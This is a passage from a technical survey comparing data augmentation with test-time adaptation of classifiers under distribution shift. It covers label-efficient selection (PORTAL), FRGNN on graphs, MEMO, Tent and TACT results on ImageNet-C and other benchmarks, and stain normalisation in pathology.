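3. Group together the images on which the candidates give the same combination of answers, such as "bus" from the source model and "lorry" from the adjusted one.
4. Estimate how common each true class is in every group, using the labels collected so far, and calculate each candidate's expected accuracy.
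5. Ask for a label from the group where it is most likely to improve the choice.
6. Stop when no rival can overtake the leading candidate with the remaining labels, or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label.

One label tests all the candidates at once, but a label for an image on which they all agree does not help to choose between them. Suppose the source model predicts "bus" and the adjusted model predicts "lorry" for a third of the images, and they agree on the rest. PORTAL starts by giving each answer a count of 0.5. If the first three labels from that third are all "bus", the counts are 3.5 and 0.5, so the source model leads. The adjusted model would need at least four "lorry" labels to overtake it. If only three labels remain in the budget, PORTAL stops without using them.

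The next table gives accuracies on PACS for a network trained on photographs. The test images came in 131 or slightly more batches, sorted either by style alone or by style and then by class.

| Rule | Accuracy, grouped by style | Accuracy, also grouped by class | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 50.88% | 50.88% | None |
| Re-estimated statistics with mirror images | 59.53% | 22.58% | None |
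| Average of the four candidates' scores | 61.34% | 45.25% | None |
| PORTAL | 59.01% | 51.28% | 164 and 188 |
| Three labels per batch where candidates differ most | 58.91% | 54.11% | 393 |
| Best candidate for every batch | 62.81% | 56.52% | All |

The fixed adjustment gained nearly 9 points when images were not grouped by class, but lost 28 when they were. PORTAL avoided almost all of this loss and kept most of the gain. It beat the source model by only 0.4 points when images were grouped by class, so its main benefit there was avoiding harm. A simpler rule that used about twice as many labels did 2.8 points better, which suggests that PORTAL sometimes stops too early. When images were grouped only by style, averaging the candidates' scores did better without any labels.

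An earlier version of the method used three labels per batch to decide whether to replace an existing model's predictions with averages over mirror images. On PACS, always replacing them lowered accuracy by 5.80 points, while replacing them only when the labels supported doing so raised it by 2.26 points. On VLCS, always replacing them lowered accuracy by 11.26 points, and using the labels to decide reduced this loss to 0.35 points. That required about 2,600 labels over 872 batches, and keeping the existing predictions throughout would have been slightly more accurate without using any labels.

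Tests with CLIP on VLCS gave similar results. PORTAL chose between four ways of making predictions and reached 83.92% with 89 labels, while always averaging over eight views of each image reached 84.10% with no labels. After Zhang and colleagues added StatA, which fits a new classifier to CLIP's features, PORTAL reached 84.58% with 96 labels, but StatA alone reached 85.11%. A good fixed rule can beat selection, but users may not know in advance which rule is good.

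When two candidates are close in accuracy, even a fair number of labels may not be enough to identify the better one. In tests on brightened and JPEG-compressed images, choosing the candidate with fewer errors on 75 randomly chosen labelled images picked the worse one 24% to 39% of the time. If the difference in accuracy is small, the wrong choice does little harm, so PORTAL does not require high confidence before it stops.

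### Using the labels for training

The same labels can also improve the candidates. On PACS, Zhang and colleagues used 393 labels to train a correction to the class scores for later batches, and about 71 of these labels also helped choose between candidates. Accuracy rose from 59.68% for the best fixed adjustment to 72.64%. On CIFAR-10-C, however, 7,065 labels left accuracy almost unchanged, at 79.66% compared with 79.65%. Labels seem to be more useful as training data when the fixed adjustments leave errors that a simple correction can be trained to fix.

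*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) also addresses when to request labels, but uses them to update the model's weights. Its method requests a label for one image per batch, in at most half of the batches. It favours batches with many confident predictions, then picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing copy of the model. On ImageNet-K, a benchmark of natural shifts, its average error was 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for a method that labels one image in every batch. The timing of labels can therefore matter as well as their number.

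### When old labels mislead

PORTAL assumes that the images people label in each group of predictions are representative of the images it has to classify in that group. If they are not, extra labels can increase its confidence in the wrong choice. It also reuses counts from earlier batches to reduce the number of labels needed, which works only while the proportions of true classes within each group stay roughly the same.

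Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke this second assumption by changing the true classes while leaving every prediction the same, so nothing in the unlabelled data revealed the change. PORTAL kept using its old counts and collected no new labels, and its accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Repeatedly reducing the weight of old counts brought accuracy back to 67.66%. But when conditions are stable, reducing that weight can use more labels than necessary. On PACS, a similar rule used 368 labels instead of 131, with no gain in accuracy.

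## Which does better when augmentation and test-time adjustment are compared or combined?

A user who doubts that a test-time adjustment will help can train on altered examples instead, or do both. To show which works best, an experiment has to start every method from the same base model and give each the same labels. It should also give them the same knowledge of the shift. If one method can use the fact that the test photographs are foggy, the others should be able to train on artificial fog. Tuning a method with test labels measures the best it could do, which may be better than what a user would get.

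Computing time is harder to equalise, because augmentation takes extra time once, during training, while adjustment takes extra time for every input. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) measured 0.97 seconds per image for MEMO, which updates the model separately for each image using 64 altered copies. If augmentation would lengthen training by a day on the same hardware, MEMO would use as much extra time after about 90,000 images. With four copies per image, MEMO takes about 0.10 seconds and would use that much time after around a million images.

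### FRGNN against graph augmentation

Ding and colleagues compared FRGNN, which gives labelled nodes features typical of their class, with three augmentation methods and with SR-GNN. Zhu and colleagues proposed SR-GNN for biased training samples. During training, it makes the embeddings of the biased training nodes resemble those of an unbiased sample. The table gives accuracies after training on biased samples.

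| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogb-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.24% | 62.23% | 62.93% | 65.84% |
| GCN with FRGNN | 74.12% | 63.47% | 65.79% | 67.35% |
| APPNP | 73.31% | 64.14% | 63.31% | 65.58% |
| APPNP with FRGNN | 78.11% | 66.73% | 65.70% | 66.20% |
| GAUG | 73.05% | 66.02% | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MH-Aug | 75.51% | 60.58% | 57.73% | 55.78% |
| KDGA | 75.40% | 61.58% | Out of memory | Out of memory |
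| SR-GNN | 76.32% | 66.26% | 65.38% | 66.50% |

FRGNN beats every rival on Cora and Citeseer, as Ding and colleagues claim, only if it may use the best of four base networks. With a GCN, it loses to MH-Aug, KDGA and SR-GNN on Cora, and to GAUG and SR-GNN on Citeseer. Much of FRGNN's 78.11% on Cora comes from APPNP, which scores 73.31% without any defence, slightly above GAUG. FRGNN improves GCN and APPNP by about the same amount.

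Ding and colleagues do not state which base network the augmentation methods used, or how they tuned them. If it was a GCN, then on Cora GAUG gained 3.8 points, KDGA 6.2 and MH-Aug 6.3, against FRGNN's 4.9. Even then the ranking is uncertain, because MH-Aug's accuracy on Cora has a standard deviation of 3.6 points over 100 runs, and those runs used only ten training sets. If most of the variation comes from the training sets, MH-Aug's 1.4-point lead over FRGNN has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

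FRGNN looks better than MH-Aug on the two larger graphs, Pubmed and ogb-arxiv. It improves on the plain GCN on both, while MH-Aug scores 5.2 points below the GCN on Pubmed and 10.1 below it on ogb-arxiv. Such large losses are surprising, because MH-Aug improved accuracy by about 1.5 points on average in its designers' tests. The biased training samples may have caused them, or MH-Aug may have been run with unsuitable settings.

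GAUG needs a lot of memory because it estimates a probability for every pair of nodes. ogb-arxiv has 169,343 nodes, so one table of probabilities takes about 115 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and the graphics card had only 24 gigabytes. Pubmed needs only 1.6 gigabytes per table, but training has to hold several tables of that size at once. FRGNN trains only a small two-layer network, which makes it more practical for large graphs.

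FRGNN also has an advantage in the accuracy comparison, because it uses the labels of the validation nodes at test time. Ding and colleagues write that WT-AWP, a training method that makes the network less sensitive to changes in its weights, beats FRGNN on Pubmed, but in their table WT-AWP scores 63.79%, two points less than a GCN with FRGNN.

FRGNN needs only a trained network, so a user could apply it to one trained with MH-Aug. Ding and colleagues did not try this combination, so their results can't show whether the two gains would add together.

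### When two defences repair the same error

Testing a combination properly requires four versions of a model: one with neither defence, two with one defence each, and one with both. The gains add up if the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains, and overlap if the combined gain is smaller. In the worst case, the model with both defences performs worse than a model with only one.

The two-feature bus classifier shows how this can happen. Adding random noise in training lowered the window score's weight from 1 to 0.25, and glare then raised every window score by 2. Suppose a test-time correction subtracts some or all of that rise.

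| Share of the shift removed at test time | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 13.9% |
| Half | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| All | 7.9% | 11.3% |

A perfect correction makes the window score as useful as it was before the glare, but the augmented classifier has learned to give that score little weight, so it does 3.4 points worse than a classifier trained without augmentation. If the correction removes only half the shift, the augmented classifier is still slightly better. Augmentation therefore protects against a poor correction and is less useful the better the correction is.

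### Image classifiers trained with augmentation

The same pattern appears in experiments on ImageNet-C. Several teams adjusted two versions of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, which alters training images by passing them through image-translation networks. The next table gives the models' corruption errors, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100%. The figures for re-estimated statistics come from Schneider and colleagues, those for MEMO and Tent from Zhang and colleagues, and those for robust pseudo-labelling from *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*.

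| Adjustment | Ordinary training | AugMix and DeepAugment | Reduction due to augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 53.6% | 23.1 |
| MEMO | 69.9% | 49.8% | 20.1 |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 62.2% | 45.4% | 16.8 |
| Tent | 54.4% | 43.5% | 10.9 |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | 50.5% | 41.7% | 8.8 |

MEMO applies AugMix's operations to copies of one test image and averages the model's predictions for them. It then takes one gradient step on all the weights to make that average more confident, and classifies the original image with the updated model. The average can be confident only if the copies get similar predictions, so the step also makes the model's predictions more consistent across the copies.

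Robust pseudo-labelling trains the normalisation layers' scales and offsets on the model's own predictions. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model gives to the predicted label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The usual loss, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, but this one never exceeds 1/q, so a wrong pseudo-label can do less damage.

Every adjustment improved both networks, and combining an adjustment with augmentation always gave the lowest error. But the gains overlapped. Robust pseudo-labelling removed 34% of the error after ordinary training and only 22% after augmentation.

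Which defence works better on its own depends on how many test images are available. With one image at a time, augmentation does much better, with an error of 53.6% against MEMO's 69.9%. With many images of the same corruption, Tent does almost as well as augmentation, and robust pseudo-labelling does better than augmentation. The self-learning study chose its settings without labels from the test corruptions, so its result is fair.

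However, each test set contains one corruption at one severity, which suits methods that pool images. Augmentation does not depend on which images arrive together. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's ordinary error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

The amount of overlap also depends on the augmentation. With AugMix as the only augmentation, the gains added up almost exactly. Schneider and colleagues found that AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 9.1 points, re-estimation by 11.5, and the two together by 20.6, so they seem to correct largely different errors. The gains also added up on ImageNet-R, where re-estimation lowered the error by 3.9 points after ordinary training and 4.3 points after training with AugMix and DeepAugment.

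The results on ImageNet-A are less favourable. Tent lowered the error of the ordinary ResNet-50 from 100.0% to 99.8%, but raised the error of the network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment from 96.1% to 96.7%. It also raised the error of a robust vision transformer, a network designed to withstand shifts, from 73.9% to 82.1%. The ordinary ResNet-50, unlike the other two, had no accuracy to lose, so these results do not show that augmentation makes adjustment harmful. MEMO, which adjusts to each image separately, lowered the error of all three networks by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points.

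Better training does not always reduce the benefit of test-time adjustment. On ImageNet-C, MEMO lowered the error of the robust vision transformer by 8.8 points, more than it did for the ordinary ResNet-50. For the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, re-estimating the batch statistics barely helped, but robust pseudo-labelling cut the error from 51.7% to 40.9%. So extensive pretraining can remove the benefit of a simple correction and still leave errors that updating the weights can fix.

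### TACT on models trained with its own alterations

TACT removes the directions in which a model's features vary across altered copies of a test input. To use it, someone must know which alterations leave the class unchanged, and that knowledge could also be used to augment the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore trained models on the alterations that TACT uses and then applied TACT to them. Together with their main results, this gives scores on three datasets for models with neither method, each method alone, and both. The scores use the same measures as before.

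| Dataset | Neither | Augmentation | TACT | Both | Sum of separate gains | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 62.31 | 74.09 | 70.17 | 77.27 | 19.64 | 14.96 |
| CivilComments | 55.38 | 64.60 | 71.80 | 68.84 | 25.64 | 13.46 |
| Birdcalls | 22.74 | 29.86 | 31.14 | 30.57 | 15.52 | 7.83 |

TACT improved every augmented model, which Liu and colleagues describe as synergy. But the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains on all three datasets, and using both defences beat the better one alone only on Camelyon17. On Birdcalls, TACT added 0.71 points to the augmented model, less than the standard deviation between runs. Liu and colleagues used test labels to choose TACT's settings from up to 128 combinations, and this selection alone could produce a gain of that size on 724 recordings.

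On CivilComments, TACT did three points better without the augmentation. One possible reason is that training on the inserted sentences makes the model's features vary less when those sentences change, so the directions of greatest variation may contain something the model needs. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their standard deviations seem to cover repeated runs of TACT on the same trained model, so part of the difference could be chance variation between the two training runs.

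The TACT results for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 leave it unclear whether the gains from augmentation and test-time adjustment overlap, because the only source model was trained with augmentation and there is no version without it for comparison. TACT raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 62.97% to 63.33%, the same gain as in the main experiment.

The comparison between augmentation and TACT alone is fairer than most, because both use the same knowledge of the shift. Augmentation did better on Camelyon17 and TACT did better on the other two datasets, though only slightly on Birdcalls. TACT had the advantage of being tuned with test labels, but it is much slower at inference. The choice of alterations may matter as much as the choice of defence. With general image operations instead of stain colour changes, TACT alone reached 79.7% on Camelyon17, higher than the table's figure for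 the two defences combined.

### Stain colour in pathology

Pathologists stain tissue before they photograph it, and the colours differ between laboratories. Developers can vary the stain colours during training or normalise them at inference. A classical normalisation method matches the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel to those of a reference image. If a channel has mean 50 and standard deviation 5 in the new image, and 60 and 10 in the reference, a value of 55 becomes 70.

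*Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019) tested both on four tasks with data from nine centres. Adding normalisation by a neural network made classification more robust, but leaving it out reduced accuracy only slightly and saved a lot of time. The paper recommends always using colour augmentation, with strong augmentation if there is no normalisation and light augmentation if there is. This fits the bus example, in which the model needs less augmentation when the correction is better. Experiments that add an adjustment but keep augmentation at full strength may therefore underestimate how well the two work together.

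Later papers disagree about how much normalisation matters for foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images. *SemaNorm* (2026) describes these models' features as relatively robust to stain variation, and normalisation as important mainly for the many systems that do not use foundation models. But *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) found that foundation models averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy on a stain-normalised dataset and 86.9% on the version without normalisation. Averaging predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of each image added only 0.3 points on either version. The study did not vary the colour augmentation in training, so it does not show whether more of it would have closed the gap.

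### Altered copies in training and at test time

Averaging predictions over altered copies of a test image can greatly reduce accuracy, even though it seems a natural complement to training on altered images. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four networks on three collections of small medical images. Averaging consistently lowered accuracy, by as much as 31.6 points for a ResNet-18 on pathology images. The main cause was that the altered copies differed from the images the networks had trained on, and stored batch statistics made the mismatch worse. Including the original image in the average reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

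The ImageNet-C results suggest that training on the same alterations isn't always enough to solve this. Averaging predictions over AugMix copies raised the corruption error of the network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment from 53.6% to 55.2%. MEMO used the same kind of copies and lowered the error to 49.8%. It uses the copies only to update the model and makes its final prediction on the original image, so it depends less on the model's accuracy on the copies. Zhang and colleagues found that MEMO's alterations did not have to match those used in training.

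Augmentation can also prepare the test-time adjustment. After ordinary training, *TTN* (2023) adds a short phase that uses altered images to simulate a shift and prepare the network's normalisation for test time. Errors tended to be lowest when the simulated corruption matched the one in the test data. With general-purpose alterations, the exact choice made little difference. Like augmentation, the method benefits from knowledge of the shift but can work without it.

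Other methods train on altered copies of the test inputs while the model is in use. *SEVA* (2025) notes that repeating this training consistently improves results but takes much longer. SEVA instead takes a single training step on a loss that bounds the average effect of many small alterations.

### Prompt tuning and test-time methods for CLIP

For CLIP, the best recent comparison combines test-time methods with prompt tuning rather than augmentation. CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, replaces the hand-written phrase "a photo of a" with a prompt learned from labelled images. Sheng and colleagues applied 15 test-time procedures to CLIP both with and without CoOp and averaged accuracy over ten datasets.

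CoOp raised accuracy from 55.84% to 56.20% before test-time adjustment, but after adjustment, 8 of the 15 procedures scored lower with CoOp than without it. The best score was 59.38% without CoOp and 58.86% with it. DPE raised accuracy by 1.8 points on ordinary CLIP but lowered it by 5.2 on the CoOp-tuned version. These results are weak evidence about augmentation, but they show that a test-time method developed on one source model may not suit a version trained differently.

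### Conditions that favour each defence

Tomar (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Learning Under Domain Shift*, considers it impractical to simulate every possible shift during training. He recommends adjusting inputs when the model's parameters must stay fixed, for example to correct differences in contrast between MRI scans. However, he found that simple image transformations could not resolve more complex shifts. The table adds the other conditions that affect the choice, with evidence from all the kinds of method described so far.

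| Condition | What it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The makers can foresee the shift | Augmentation that resembles it, possibly with a light correction at test time | Strong for image corruptions and stain colour. TACT alone did better on CivilComments. |
| Nobody foresaw the shift, but it affects all inputs alike | Test-time adjustment of an augmented model | Strong for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Few experiments cross the two defences on newer models. |
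| Users cannot access the weights | Correcting the input | Moderate. Gains on ImageNet-C are real but usually smaller than those from updating weights. |
| Large batches arrive from one source, with all classes mixed | Re-estimating batch statistics or updating weights, together with augmentation | Strong for networks with batch normalisation, weaker for others. |
| Inputs arrive singly or sorted by class | Augmentation, or a method that treats each input separately | Strong. Several teams found that Tent and similar methods fail here. |
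| Some test data have labels | Using the labels to choose or train an adjustment, or FRGNN on graphs whose linked nodes tend to share a class | Moderate for choosing an adjustment. Weak for FRGNN, because its rivals had fewer labels at test time. |
| An attacker knows of the defence | Adversarial training | Strong against controllers such as CLC-NN, which added almost nothing to adversarially trained networks. Moderate against purification. |
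| Answers must arrive quickly | Augmentation, with re-estimated statistics if the network allows it | Strong that slow methods lose their advantage. The best choice varies with the hardware. |
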